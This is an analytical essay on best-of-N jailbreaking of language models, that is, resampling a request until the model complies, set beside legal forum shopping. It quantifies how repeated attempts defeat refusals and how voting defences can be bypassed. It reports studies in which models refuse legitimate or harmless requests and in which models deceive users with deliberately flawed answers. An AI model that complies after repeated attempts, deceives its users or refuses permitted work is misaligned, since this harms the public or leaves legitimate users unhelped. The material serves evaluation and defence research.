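Hughes and colleagues wrote that their attack "may eventually jailbreak any target request", but that much larger experiments would be needed to confirm this. By the single-request formula, the claim holds for any request with p above zero, because (1 − p)^N approaches zero as N grows. It remains unclear whether some requests have a p of exactly zero, or one too small to matter in practice.

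In a trivial sense, p is almost never zero. A model that draws each word at random gives every possible word some chance, and therefore every possible text, including a complete answer to the worst request. But a long answer takes hundreds of draws, and if the model gives many of the needed words a very low probability, the combined probability can be less than 1 in 10^50. Many systems also discard unlikely words before each draw. Nguyen and colleagues, for instance, let Llama 2 choose only among the 40 highest-scoring candidates. Such a cutoff gives some texts a probability of exactly zero for a given prompt.

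The fitted curves cannot show whether the success rate would eventually approach 100 percent, because that limit is built into them. In the formula of Hughes and colleagues, a × N^(−b) approaches zero as N grows, so the success rate must approach 100 percent whatever values a and b take. The Beta distribution likewise cannot represent a group of requests with a p of exactly zero. If 10 percent of requests were unbreakable, the curve would level off at 90 percent, but over the range researchers have tested, it could be hard to distinguish from one that keeps climbing.

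The direct evidence leaves both possibilities open. With up to 10,000 attempts per request, about 35 of the 159 requests still counted as failures on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 80 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. For some of these, the attack had stopped early at a success that the researchers later rejected. On the rest, all 10,000 attempts failed, which is compatible with a p of either 0.03 percent or zero.

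Grading errors make the hardest requests look easier to break than they are. On Qwen 2.5 3B, Biroli's main grader found at least 90 successes for each of the 400 requests. When an answer counted only if a second grader agreed, 39 requests never succeeded in 10,000 attempts, and 43 never did on the 7-billion-parameter version. Biroli then checked a sample of answers by hand. For the 20 hardest requests, only 2 of the 97 answers that the main grader alone had marked as harmful were actually harmful.

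Even if every p is above zero, the number of attempts needed can be impractically large. With the values of a and b that Schaeffer and colleagues fitted, reaching an average success rate of 99 percent would take about 160,000 attempts per request on GPT-4o mini, 130 million on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and more than 80 billion on Gemini 1.5 Pro. These figures extrapolate the curves far beyond the data, and an upward drift in the exponent would reduce them, perhaps by a lot. At one attempt per second, 130 million attempts would take about four years, and Anthropic withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet sooner than that. An attacker could send many attempts at once, but only if the service accepted them all.

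## Testing a model against repeated requests

The curves in the last section are based on measured success rates, which depend on what the tester chose to count. The average success rate of single attempts describes what one-time users get. For a persistent requester, the relevant measure is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds before time or money runs out. In 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked excellent on the first measure and poor on the second.

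### Which figures to report

A test that tries each request once can mislead, even about users who ask only once. Larsen found that single answers from Llama 3.1 8B matched the verdict from many samples 98.7 percent of the time at a temperature of zero and 90.3 percent at a temperature of 1. Larsen recommends one sample per request at temperature zero, three at low temperatures, more at higher ones, and ten when a test mixes temperatures.

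Those sample sizes are large enough to find a model's usual response, but far too small to find a rare one. Ten refusals in a row are compatible with a probability of compliance, p, of 26 percent.

Testers measuring resistance to persistence should therefore report the success rate after one attempt and after many, and specify the number of attempts. In the 2024 experiments, the success rate was about 50 percent for GPT-4o after 100 attempts and for Gemini 1.5 Pro after 10,000, which are very different levels of protection. Testers should also state whether each attempt started a new conversation and whether the wording changed. Ideally, the maximum number of attempts would match the number the real service allows one person.

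Sonnet's 78 percent attack success rate after 10,000 attempts is based on 159 requests. If these were a random sample of what attackers might ask, the 95 percent margin of error would be about six percentage points. Testing more requests would shrink that margin, but raising the limit to a million attempts would not.

Feng and colleagues found something similar for forecasts. In a simulation with 159 requests, 50 attempts at each gave nearly as precise an estimate of the spread of p as 1,000 did. Quadrupling the number of requests roughly halves the remaining error. For forecasting on a fixed budget, a tester will therefore usually gain more from adding requests than from making more than about 50 attempts at each. A tester who wants to know whether the hardest requests ever succeed still has to make the attempts.

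The software that Feng and colleagues released with their paper can give a 95 percent interval for each forecast. The interval accounts for random variation in the sampling but not for a faulty grader or a curve of the wrong shape, and Biroli's results suggest that the shape is somewhat wrong.

Feng and colleagues warn that a forecast holds only for the requests, attack, model and grader used to produce it. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, are based on comparing success rates that do not measure the same thing.

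### What counts as a success

The loosest standard a tester can use is to count any reply that is not a refusal as a success, and the strictest is to count only replies that would help someone do the harmful thing. Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, define the strictest standard as requiring a reply to be relevant to the request, factually correct, in a workable order and complete enough to use.

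It is worth measuring both whether an instance allows a forbidden request and whether its answer is useful to the requester. A developer needs to know when an instance has allowed such a request, even if the instructions it gave were wrong. But wrong instructions may be useless to the requester, so counting every permissive ruling overstates what the requester gains by asking repeatedly. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) separates replies into refusals, irrelevant answers, unhelpful answers, incorrect answers and successes. Its manual analysis found that widely used graders based on GPT-4 overestimate the success rate by 27 percent on average.

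Some grading errors are crude. In an example from *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), a model warned to keep people away from laundry detergent packets, and the grader scored this as a successful jailbreak. Others are harder to catch. Wu and colleagues collected 154 replies in which models, instead of refusing, deceived the user with answers that looked harmful but contained deliberate mistakes. Five existing grading methods accepted 57 to 96 percent of these replies as successes.

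Wu and colleagues' own method splits a reply into steps, checks each step with a web search, and then checks whether the steps come in a possible order. It did better but still accepted 42 percent of the deceptive replies, which is high. Wu and colleagues did not verify that all 154 were wrong, so some of the acceptances may have been correct.

The order of the steps had little effect on some graders. Wu and colleagues took 137 ordinary how-to guides and rearranged each so that at least one step came before something it depended on. Three of the five existing methods changed their verdict on at most 17 percent of the guides they had first accepted, compared with 61 percent for the new method.

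Wu and colleagues applied their standard to samples of replies that four public test collections had labeled as successful jailbreaks. In three of the four collections, it rejected between 22 and 51 percent of the sampled replies. The true share of useless replies could be higher because the method accepts many deceptive ones, though it presumably also rejects some useful ones.

### How small grading errors add up

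Suppose a model refuses a set of forbidden requests every time, and the grader mistakes a small share f of the refusals for harmful answers. If the mistakes are independent,

apparent success rate at N = 1 − (1 − f)^N

This is the formula for repeated attempts with the grader's error rate in place of p. The true success rate is zero throughout, but the apparent rate, in percent, looks like this:

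| Grader's error rate | 1 attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5 | 63 | over 99.9 |

A tester who checked the grader against 300 hand-labeled refusals would probably find no mistakes in any of the three cases. To show that the grader's error rate is below 1 in 10,000, the tester would need about 30,000 labeled refusals with no grader errors.

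Having a person read only the answers that the grader flags takes much less work. With 100 requests, a grader that wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 answers, and a limit of 10,000 attempts per request, the software would make more than 600,000 attempts but flag only about 63 answers. A careful reader would reject all 63, which would bring the success rate back to zero.

Stopping after a false alarm also makes the measured success rate too low. Suppose a model answers a request once in 10,000 attempts on average, and the grader raises false alarms equally often. Over 10,000 attempts, the grader has an 86 percent chance of flagging at least one answer. Half of the first flags are false alarms, so a tester who checks only the first flagged answer, as Hughes and colleagues did, records a success rate of 43 percent. A tester who resumes after each false alarm records the correct rate of 63 percent.

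Errors in the other direction, where a grader misses real successes, do less damage when requests are repeated. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight grading methods and found that StrongREJECT, which scores whether a reply refuses and how convincing and specific it is, recognized only 26 percent of real successes. With one attempt per request, such a grader would miss about three quarters of the successes. But if a request has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on each attempt, the grader would still have a 92 percent chance of recording a success within 1,000 attempts, provided that it does not keep missing the same kind of answer.

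A lenient grader's errors matter more when a request is repeated many times. *JailMeter* reports that the grader from a paper on an attack called ADC was 80 percent accurate and found 85 percent of the real successes, but only 53 percent of the answers it flagged were real successes. These figures imply that about 22 percent of all answers were real successes and that the grader wrongly flagged about 21 percent of the rest. If only 1 percent of answers were real successes, as might happen in a long attack, the same error rates would make about 96 percent of its flags false. The actual share would probably be lower, because most answers in a long attack are plain refusals, which are easier to recognize than failed attempts to comply.

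StrongREJECT's score also shows that a grader's strictness can vary between tests. In Wu and colleagues' test of deceptive replies, StrongREJECT was the most lenient of the five methods and accepted 96 percent of the replies. The two tests used different answers and different definitions of success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* reports that changing the language model that applies the method, with the instructions fixed, can also substantially alter the success rate.

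The effect of a stricter standard of usefulness on the success rate depends on why answers fail it. Suppose each attempt at a request has a 1 percent chance of getting a permissive answer, and half of those answers are wrong at random. The strict standard then cuts the chance of success from 1 to 0.5 percent with one attempt and from 63 to 39 percent with 100, but the chance is still above 99 percent with 1,000. The requester needs about twice as many attempts for the same chance of success. If the model instead lacks the knowledge to answer half of the requests correctly, more attempts will not help with those, and the strict standard halves the success rate at every N.

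### When the requester cannot check the answer

These calculations count a success as soon as one attempt is correct, but the requester still has to recognize the correct answer. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied this problem in programming, where a developer can have a model write solutions until one passes a set of tests. They generated at least 200 solutions per task on one benchmark, accepted those that passed its ordinary tests, and then ran these through a much more thorough set. Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often than those from stronger models.

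More attempts do not cure this. If c is the chance that a single attempt produces a correct answer that passes the check, and w is the chance that it produces a wrong answer that passes, then

chance that the first accepted answer is correct = c ÷ (c + w)

The number of attempts does not appear in the formula. If c is 0.1 percent and w is 0.3 percent, the accepted answer is wrong three times out of four, whether it took ten attempts or ten thousand. More attempts only make it more likely that some answer is accepted.

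Over a whole set of tasks, the accepted answers get worse as the limit on attempts rises. The model solves the easy tasks within a few tries, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where wrong answers that pass the tests are more common. The same can happen in jailbreak testing, as Biroli's hand check of the hardest requests showed.

Stroebl and colleagues then weighed the harm from wrong solutions against the benefit of correct ones. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that comparison, even if the attempts themselves were free. The best limit was much higher for some models when mistakes did little harm, and it fell to zero when the harm was large enough.

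The experiments covered only code, but the reasoning also applies to a requester who relies on an unreliable check. The only conclusive way to check a dangerous laboratory procedure may be to carry it out, and a mistake could be damaging or fatal. Such a requester might gain little from the hundredth attempt. Someone who wants an insulting speech doesn't face that risk, because they can see at once whether it is what they wanted.

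A requester can also collect many permissive answers and trust the version that appears most often. This works if the model usually gets the procedure right and its errors vary. Stroebl and colleagues note that the gains from voting level off quickly, and that voting can reduce accuracy on hard tasks, where the most common answer may be wrong.

A litigant who finds a favorable court does not have this problem. Keeton could read the jury's verdict, and the award was worth two million dollars whether or not the jury had understood the evidence. A judgment is binding because a court issued it, at least until a higher court reverses it. A model's instructions have no such authority, so getting the model to comply can be worthless if its answer is wrong.

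### How accurate jailbroken answers are

Testing whether jailbroken answers are correct is awkward, because few people can grade a weapon design and nobody should want to test one. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by making models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They then applied eight jailbreaks and measured

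jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) ÷ normal accuracy

The normal accuracy is that of the same model before it learned to refuse, and the second figure counts only questions that the jailbroken model answered. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 94 percent of the school problems right. The most damaging attack had a tax of about 91 percent on these problems, leaving roughly 8 percent correct. Some other attacks had almost no tax, so learning to refuse had not destroyed the model's ability. An attack's success rate did not predict its tax.

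In another test, Nikolić and colleagues reworded school problems to mention bombs or drugs, which triggered Claude 3.5 Haiku's own refusals. Two attacks got answers more than 99 percent of the time, but accuracy fell by up to 26 percent, a loss that counting non-refusals would have missed.

More recent evidence suggests that developers can no longer count on jailbreaks to make a model less capable. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Anthropic researchers Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. On average, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost only 7.7 percent. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on this loss of capability when arguing that a model is safe.

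Nikolić and colleagues had found no such benefit from capability when they compared Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. The two studies used different attacks and tasks, and the Llama models all belong to one older generation. The Anthropic results are the better guide for current models, but multiple-choice questions are a mild test because each requires only one correct choice, while a long procedure can go wrong at many steps. Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test that required a version of Opus 4.6 to carry out a task, a smaller group of jailbreaks reduced its performance by an average of 40 percent.

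None of the eight attacks that Nikolić and colleagues tested used the random text changes from the 2024 experiments. Scrambled letters might make a question slightly harder to answer, but resampling doesn't change the question. If a model complies with a plain request after fifty refusals, its answer should therefore be about as accurate as its usual answers, unless it is deliberately deceptive.

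### Results for recent models

A large recent test of forbidden user requests made relatively few attempts at each one. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of automated attack, and had every apparent success independently regraded. It reports hundreds of thousands of attempts in total. Even a million would average only about 64 per request for each model, and a request that failed 64 times in a row could still have a success rate per attempt (p) of nearly 5 percent. Such a test can show which subjects are weakly protected, but it can't rule out success for someone who tries thousands of times.

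Developers publish their own results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's card for Opus 5 describes single-turn tests, which use one message, and multi-turn tests, which continue the conversation. According to the card, Opus 5 handled harmful requests better on the claude.ai website, where Anthropic adds safety instructions, than through the programming interface without them. An attacker automating thousands of attempts would more likely use the programming interface, so results from the website could understate the risk from repetition.

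A multi-turn test can expose weaknesses that a single-message test misses, but it does not test resampling. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a report from the networking company Cisco, found that single-turn and multi-turn tests ranked closed commercial models in different orders. Repeated attempts in fresh conversations could produce yet another order.

More figures by number of attempts are available for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document so that an AI agent working for another person will follow them. This is a different problem because the user has not asked for anything forbidden, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys the attacker. Good results on prompt injection therefore do not show that the model would also refuse a user who keeps making a forbidden request.

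The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections against Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. A comparison of system cards by the news site VentureBeat lists the 100-attempt figure for Opus 4.5 but marks the corresponding figures for GPT-5 and two older OpenAI entries as not published.

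The setting can matter as much as the number of attempts, so an attack success rate at 200 attempts is meaningless without it. VentureBeat reports that in one test, where Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200. Additional safeguards lowered the 200-attempt rate to 57.1 percent. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without the additional safeguards.

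Later models do better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that in another Gray Swan test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. When Opus 5 controlled a web browser, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. If those scenarios are typical of what attackers try, the true success rate under the same test is probably below about 2.3 percent.

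## When asking again is legitimate

The jailbreak tests in the last section count it as a failure when a model refuses a request and then complies when asked again. But sometimes the refusal was the mistake, and a user who asks again is correcting it. Lawyers have long had a similar disagreement about whether a litigant who looks for a friendlier court is abusing the legal system or using it as intended.

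### Whether litigants should choose their court

Critics object that forum shopping makes results depend on tactics as well as on the merits. Clermont and Eisenberg (1997), in *Simplifying the Choice of Forum*, examined three million federal civil cases. Among cases that went to judgment, plaintiffs won 58 percent of those that stayed where they were filed and 29 percent of those transferred to another court. Transferred cases may be weaker to begin with, so the transfer may not explain the whole gap. But Clermont and Eisenberg conclude that the plaintiff's initial choice is "a little too wide to be just."

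*Shopping for a Venue* (Norwood, 1996) also argues against unrestricted choice, after criticizing a Supreme Court decision in favor of a couple named Ferens. The couple had missed Pennsylvania's deadline for an injury claim against the manufacturer John Deere, so they filed in Mississippi, which allowed six years, and then asked for a transfer to Pennsylvania. The Supreme Court let them keep Mississippi's time limit after the transfer, though someone with the same injury and a less inventive lawyer would have gotten nothing.

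Defenders of forum shopping reply that it is ordinary advocacy. *In Defense of Forum Shopping* (Algero, 1999) recalls that law schools taught students that "selecting" a court was necessary but "shopping" for one was taboo, although lawyers do much the same thing in both cases and could face a malpractice claim for not doing it. Algero still wants lawmakers to remove choices that make equal protection of the law impossible. *The Forum Game* (Bassett, 2006) attributes hostility to forum shopping to the mistaken beliefs that each case has one proper court and one proper law. States may pass different laws, so different results are part of the design. Bassett also draws on *Forum Shopping Reconsidered* (1990), an unsigned Harvard Law Review note, which accepts that consistent outcomes are fundamental to nearly any legal system. But it points out that defendants have advantages too, such as the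 cost of suing and their control of the evidence, so ending forum shopping would not make the two sides equal.

A choice of courts can also help a claimant when one forum fails to deal with a claim. Bookman (2016), in *The Unsung Virtues of Global Forum Shopping*, describes an Austrian law student who filed privacy complaints against Facebook with an Irish regulator in 2013. The regulator was slow, so the student withdrew most of the complaints and filed again in Austria. Dodson (2025), in *The Culture of Forum Shopping in the United States*, writes that most countries give litigants much less choice than the United States does, so defenders of forum shopping are partly defending a feature of American law.

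Bassett's argument fits a user who switches models better than one who resamples, because a single model has one proper law and nobody chose the variation between its responses. The critics' complaint about unequal treatment fully applies to resampling, because two users with the same harmless request can get different results by chance. But asking again is the quickest way for the unlucky user to get the result the other received.

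Even the defenders of forum shopping object to refiling after a loss. Bassett accepts sanctions for a lawyer who refiles a suit without acknowledging its final dismissal, and quotes Algero's finding that the published sanctions cases involved lawyers who lost and then filed a new suit instead of appealing. *SAD Scheme Lawyers Sanctioned for Judge-Shopping* (2025), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes a court that punished a plaintiff for refiling. After losing rulings about which defendants it could sue together, the plaintiff filed in Pennsylvania and declared the new case unrelated to the old one. The court awarded attorneys' fees and permanently dismissed the claims against the defendants named in both suits. The Alabama lawyers, by contrast, dropped their suits before any such loss.

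Algero objects to the lawyers refiling after a loss because they bypassed an appeal. Chatbot users usually have no way to appeal a refusal, so this objection usually doesn't apply to them, although a literal ban on refiling would condemn everyone who presses "regenerate" after a refusal. How much this difference matters depends on how often models refuse requests they should grant.

### Refusals of harmless or justified requests

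*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested requests for help getting around rules that arguably do not deserve obedience. A language model wrote 1,290 short pleas for help, involving 19 kinds of authority from national governments to landlords. In most of them, the body behind the rule had no right to impose it, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a compelling reason for an exception. The rule was sound in the remaining cases, which served as a control. Automated checks removed cases in which a politically moderate observer would not see the problem immediately.

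Eighteen model configurations from seven families answered the requests at a temperature of zero, and GPT-5.4 classified the answers. The models failed to help with 75.4 percent of the 19,430 requests about defective rules. Even when the request called for no dangerous knowledge, they failed to help 59.6 percent of the time. They helped with only 4.2 percent of the requests to evade sound rules, so they distinguished to some extent between the two kinds of request.

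These figures probably overstate how often the models were plainly wrong. Pattison and colleagues count an answer as a refusal if it offers sympathy or suggests legal channels but doesn't give the help the user asked for, and many people would consider such an answer reasonable. The study also treats each user's story as true, whereas a deployed model gets only one side of a dispute and cannot check it.

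Asking the same model again might not help these users much. In 56.5 percent of the refusals, the model had considered whether the rule deserved obedience and declined anyway, so explaining the injustice more fully would not necessarily change the answer. The study collected only one answer per request, so it does not show whether resampling would change it. Switching models clearly could, since the GPT-5.4 models helped with 8 to 11 percent of the requests about defective rules and Grok 4 helped with 58 percent. But Grok 4 also helped evade a third of the sound rules, so a user who switched to it would have a better chance of getting help whether or not they deserved it.

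The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) gives some evidence about repetition. In March 2026 the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, sent political requests to ten models from six companies, five times each at a temperature of 1. The requests concerned ten places, five of which actively punish criticism of the authorities, including China and Thailand, and five of which do not, including Japan and the United States. The models refused 34 percent of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the restrictive places and 14 percent about the permissive ones. The Board sent the requests from Australia, where such criticism is legal.

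The table shows how often Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025, refused to make a protest flyer criticizing a named leader.

| Refusals in five attempts | Leader |
|---|---|
| 5 | Xi Jinping, Mohammed bin Salman, King Vajiralongkorn |
| 4 | Recep Tayyip Erdogan, Lai Ching-te |
| 2 | Shigeru Ishiba |
| 1 | Gabriel Boric |
| 0 | Donald Trump, King Charles III |

A user who was refused a flyer about Boric, then president of Chile, would probably have gotten one on the next try. Resampling might never have produced a flyer about Xi, although five refusals in a row are compatible with a 45 percent chance of success per attempt. Grok 4 Fast never refused to write a flyer about anyone, so switching to it would have worked in both cases.

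Sonnet's stated reasons for refusing were little help in deciding whether to ask again. In one refusal about Erdogan, it wrote that it could not make such flyers about any political figure, "regardless of country", yet it made all ten that the Oversight Board requested about Trump and Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its refusal does not reliably identify the cause.

The Board used the programming interface and switched off the cloud providers' additional filters, so ordinary chatbot users may get different results.

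### What more attempts add for proper and forbidden requests

A request is proper if the specification, correctly applied, allows it. In this example, a model refuses 10 percent of proper requests and grants 1 percent of forbidden ones, and each attempt is independent. The table shows the percentage of requests granted at least once.

| Attempts | Proper requests | Forbidden requests |
|---|---|---|
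| 1 | 90 | 1 |
| 2 | 99 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 99.9 | 3.0 |
| 10 | over 99.9 | 9.6 |
| 100 | over 99.9 | 63 |

The second attempt adds nine percentage points for proper requests and about one for forbidden requests. The third adds a little under one point to each, and after that almost all of the percentage-point gain goes to forbidden requests. If proper requests are 99 times as common, the third and fourth attempts still help more people with proper requests than with forbidden ones, but the fifth does not. An honest user therefore gains nearly everything from the first few tries, so a cap on attempts after that would affect them little.

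Under these assumptions, persistence is also evidence that a request is forbidden. Suppose 990 people have proper requests, ten have forbidden ones, and all of them keep trying until they succeed. After three refusals, about one of the 990 and nearly all of the ten are still asking.

Real refusals are correlated across attempts. Jordan found that first refusals were usually stable, and Sonnet refused all 15 flyers about Xi, bin Salman and Vajiralongkorn. So suppose instead that the model always refuses 5 percent of proper requests, and that its other wrong refusals are spread randomly over the remaining 95 percent. A single attempt still succeeds 90 percent of the time, but three attempts, or even a hundred, raise that only to 95 percent.

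Forbidden requests also differ in how likely they are to succeed. If one in ten has a 10 percent chance per attempt and the rest have none, the average success rate for one attempt is still 1 percent. It rises to 2.7 percent after three attempts and levels off at 10 percent, well short of 63 percent. The 2024 experiments suggest that an attacker could exceed that limit by changing the wording.

With this change, people whom the model has wrongly refused now outnumber people with forbidden requests among those who persist. After three refusals, about 50 of the 990 people with proper requests are still asking, compared with about ten people with forbidden ones. Resampling will never help those 50, and a company that treated a fourth attempt as a sign of bad intent would mostly be punishing people its model had wrongly refused.

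The split between random and permanent refusals is invented, and honest users probably give up sooner than malicious ones. Even so, a company would need to know how many legitimate requests its model always refuses before drawing conclusions about a user from persistence alone.

### Four people who ask again

Suppose a nurse asks for the maximum daily dose of a common painkiller. The model refuses, perhaps because someone planning an overdose could ask the same question, and the nurse presses "regenerate". A novelist rewords a request for a scene in which a character builds a bomb. A tenant asks twice whether a lease clause is enforceable and weighs both answers. Someone else requests working bomb instructions 200 times. If the model has a 1 percent chance of complying on each attempt, the chance that it complies at least once is 87 percent.

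The last person made more attempts than the others, but that is only a difference of degree. A novelist could easily reword a difficult scene twenty times in an afternoon, and the instructions would have been just as harmful if the last person had gotten them on the first try. Two hundred attempts show determination and raise the chance of success, but they don't make a harmless request harmful.

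Discarding contrary answers is a more promising test, since it distinguishes the tenant from the person who wants bomb instructions. But it also counts against the nurse, who ignores a refusal and keeps the answer. Whether discarding a reply is legitimate depends on what it contained. A bare refusal contains no information about the dose, so the nurse loses nothing by ignoring it. If the nurse asks again and gets two different doses, discarding one would be reckless, and the disagreement is a reason to check a drug reference. The tenant could fairly collect ten opinions on the lease, but would mislead the landlord by presenting the one favorable answer as representative of the model's answers. The plaintiff in Pennsylvania made a similar mistake by concealing the earlier case.

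A user's intent affects how much we blame them, but it does not settle whether the model should have answered. A curious student who extracts working bomb instructions and posts them online may cause as much harm as someone who wanted them for an attack. The model also cannot verify intent, because a novelist and a would-be bomber can send the same words, and anyone can claim to be a nurse.

Whether the novelist can legitimately ask again depends on what the rewording changes. If the novelist takes out the quantities and asks for a description of the character's fear instead, the request is milder, and the model can properly grant it after refusing the first. If the novelist only adds misspellings until the model supplies a usable recipe, the request is still the same, and calling the result fiction does not make the recipe less useful.

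The four therefore differ most clearly in whether the refusal was right. Asking again can correct a mistaken refusal, but when the refusal was right, it exploits the model's mistake in later complying. This distinction is difficult to apply because the person judging the refusal is the one who was refused.

How far a company can let users overrule the model by asking again depends on how much harm a wrong grant could do. A flyer or an opinion about a lease does little damage, even if the user's judgment is bad. The painkiller question is harder because a wrong grant could contribute to a death, but the dose is in ordinary reference works, and a refusal could also hurt a patient. With bomb instructions, one mistaken user in a million may be too many. A chemist with a good reason for wanting them can fairly object to being refused, but resampling is not a safe remedy.

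*Procedure, Substance, and Judge Shopping* suggests that the only realistic answer to judge shopping may be to let both parties do some of it, but a conversation with a model has no opposing party whose choices could balance the user's.

A refusal can follow the specification and still be unjust. *Blind Refusal* includes a scenario in which a journalist wants help evading authoritarian censorship. If a company's policy forbids that help, the journalist who keeps asking is seeking an exception the policy does not grant, but may still be morally right to ask. Bookman's defense of multiple forums is strongest in this case, because another company may have written a better rule.

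## Ways to limit the gain from repeated requests

American courts have fought judge shopping mainly by taking the choice of judge away from the plaintiff. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, adopted a rule for lawsuits that seek to block or compel a law or government policy statewide or nationwide. A court should draw the judge for such a case at random from the entire district, not just from the division where the plaintiff filed. Under this rule, plaintiffs can't pick a judge by filing in a division that has only one. According to U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024), having a nearby court hear the case matters less when the ruling will affect people far away.

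The policy is not binding. Three days later, *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts* (Van Tatenhove, 2024) told judges that the policy did not impair their discretion over how to assign cases. To close one loophole, the guidance says that if a plaintiff files a modest local suit and then asks for statewide relief within thirty days, the judge should send the case back for a district-wide draw.

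The Northern District of Texas, where Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk was hearing every case filed in Amarillo, declined to adopt the policy. The district's chief judge said it was too large and that random assignment would be hard to organize, KERA News (2024) reported. Law professor Paul Gugliuzza called the policy "entirely toothless," according to the Daily Journal's *Texas judges reject US courts anti judge shopping guidelines*.

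Random assignment stops people from choosing their judge only if they cannot keep drawing. The same Texas district does assign cases at random within its Dallas division, and *Special Order No. 3-359* (2026) gives each of ten judges between 5 and 12 percent of the civil cases. A plaintiff who wants a judge with a 12 percent share will probably get a different one. But if the plaintiff could drop the case and refile it for free, ten filings would give a 72 percent chance of getting that judge at least once.

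Chatbot users cannot choose which instance answers them, and the Judicial Conference wanted the same for plaintiffs and judges. But users can repeat a request as often as they like, so more randomness would not help. A remedy has to make instances answer the same request consistently, take earlier refusals into account, or prevent a single permissive response from being enough.

### Making rulings agree

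Plaintiffs would have no reason to shop for a court if every court applied the same law in the same way. The Erie doctrine, named after a 1938 Supreme Court decision, partly achieves this. A federal court that hears a dispute under state law must apply that state's law, so a plaintiff cannot get a better rule simply by suing in federal rather than state court. In *Ferens v. John Deere*, the case that Norwood criticized, the Supreme Court applied a similar idea to transfers by requiring the new court to use the law that the original court would have used.

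Neither doctrine removes the differences between states, so the couple in that case kept the deadline they had gone to Mississippi to find.

Instances of one model share a specification, so the variation is in how they apply it. Rewriting the rules more clearly can reduce that variation, as He and colleagues found. A developer can also train a model to give the same ruling on many versions of a request, but the training may not cover the version an attacker tries next. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic in which training a model on successful attacks did not reliably generalize, for example from ordinary text to code.

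Even partial success at this kind of training slows an attacker down. If it reduces the chance of compliance per attempt from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, an attacker needs about 690 attempts instead of 69 for an even chance of success. At the price Hughes and colleagues gave for GPT-4o, the cost rises from about $6 to about $62.

Lowering the temperature barely weakened the 2024 attack on some models, because the attacker also varied the wording. A lower temperature would have a larger effect on honest users who press "regenerate" without rewording their question. A nurse whose question about a painkiller is mistakenly refused at a temperature of zero will nearly always get the same refusal when she tries again.

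Voting has a similar weakness. A company could have the model rule on each prompt five times and follow the majority. If each ruling on a prompt has a 1 percent chance of being permissive, the majority will be permissive only about once in 100,000 tries, and an attacker will need about a thousand times as many attempts. But the 1 percent in a best-of-N attack is usually an average over many wordings, some of which the model accepts most of the time, and a majority vote would let those through. Hughes and colleagues' repeat tests suggest that Claude 3.5 Sonnet would normally have accepted about half of the prompts that had succeeded against it, so an attacker would have needed perhaps twice as many attempts with voting. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, which would normally have refused most of the successful prompts, the increase would have been closer to sevenfold.

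Armstrong and colleagues instead applied voting to prompts before the main model receives them. A separate model reads each prompt several times and votes each time on whether it is dangerous or looks like a jailbreak attempt. The scoring favors caution. Each "yes" adds two points, each "no" subtracts one, and a positive total blocks the prompt, so two "yes" votes out of five are enough, or nine out of 25.

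The table shows the percent chance that this rule blocks a prompt, depending on how often a single reading would flag it. These are the chances if the readings are independent.

| One reading | Five readings | 25 readings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | under 0.001 |
| 20 | 26 | 5 |
| 50 | 81 | 95 |
| 90 | 99.95 | nearly 100 |

More readings make the check more consistent, and for most prompts also more accurate. The exception is a dangerous prompt that a single reading flags only 20 percent of the time. Going from five readings to 25 reduces the chance of blocking it from 26 to 5 percent, because most of the extra readings also miss the danger. In the experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet read one such prompt, a scrambled request for racist invective, five times and voted to let it through each time.

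### Making earlier refusals count

A court system can also limit how often a plaintiff may try, even if its judges still differ. Preclusion generally stops the loser from suing again after a final judgment, and the two-dismissal rule stops plaintiffs who keep dropping their cases and refiling them. A group of related companies lost all of their claims against a law firm because of the two-dismissal rule in the Fifth Circuit's *Cabot Golf CL-PP 1, LLC v. Nixon Peabody, LLP*.

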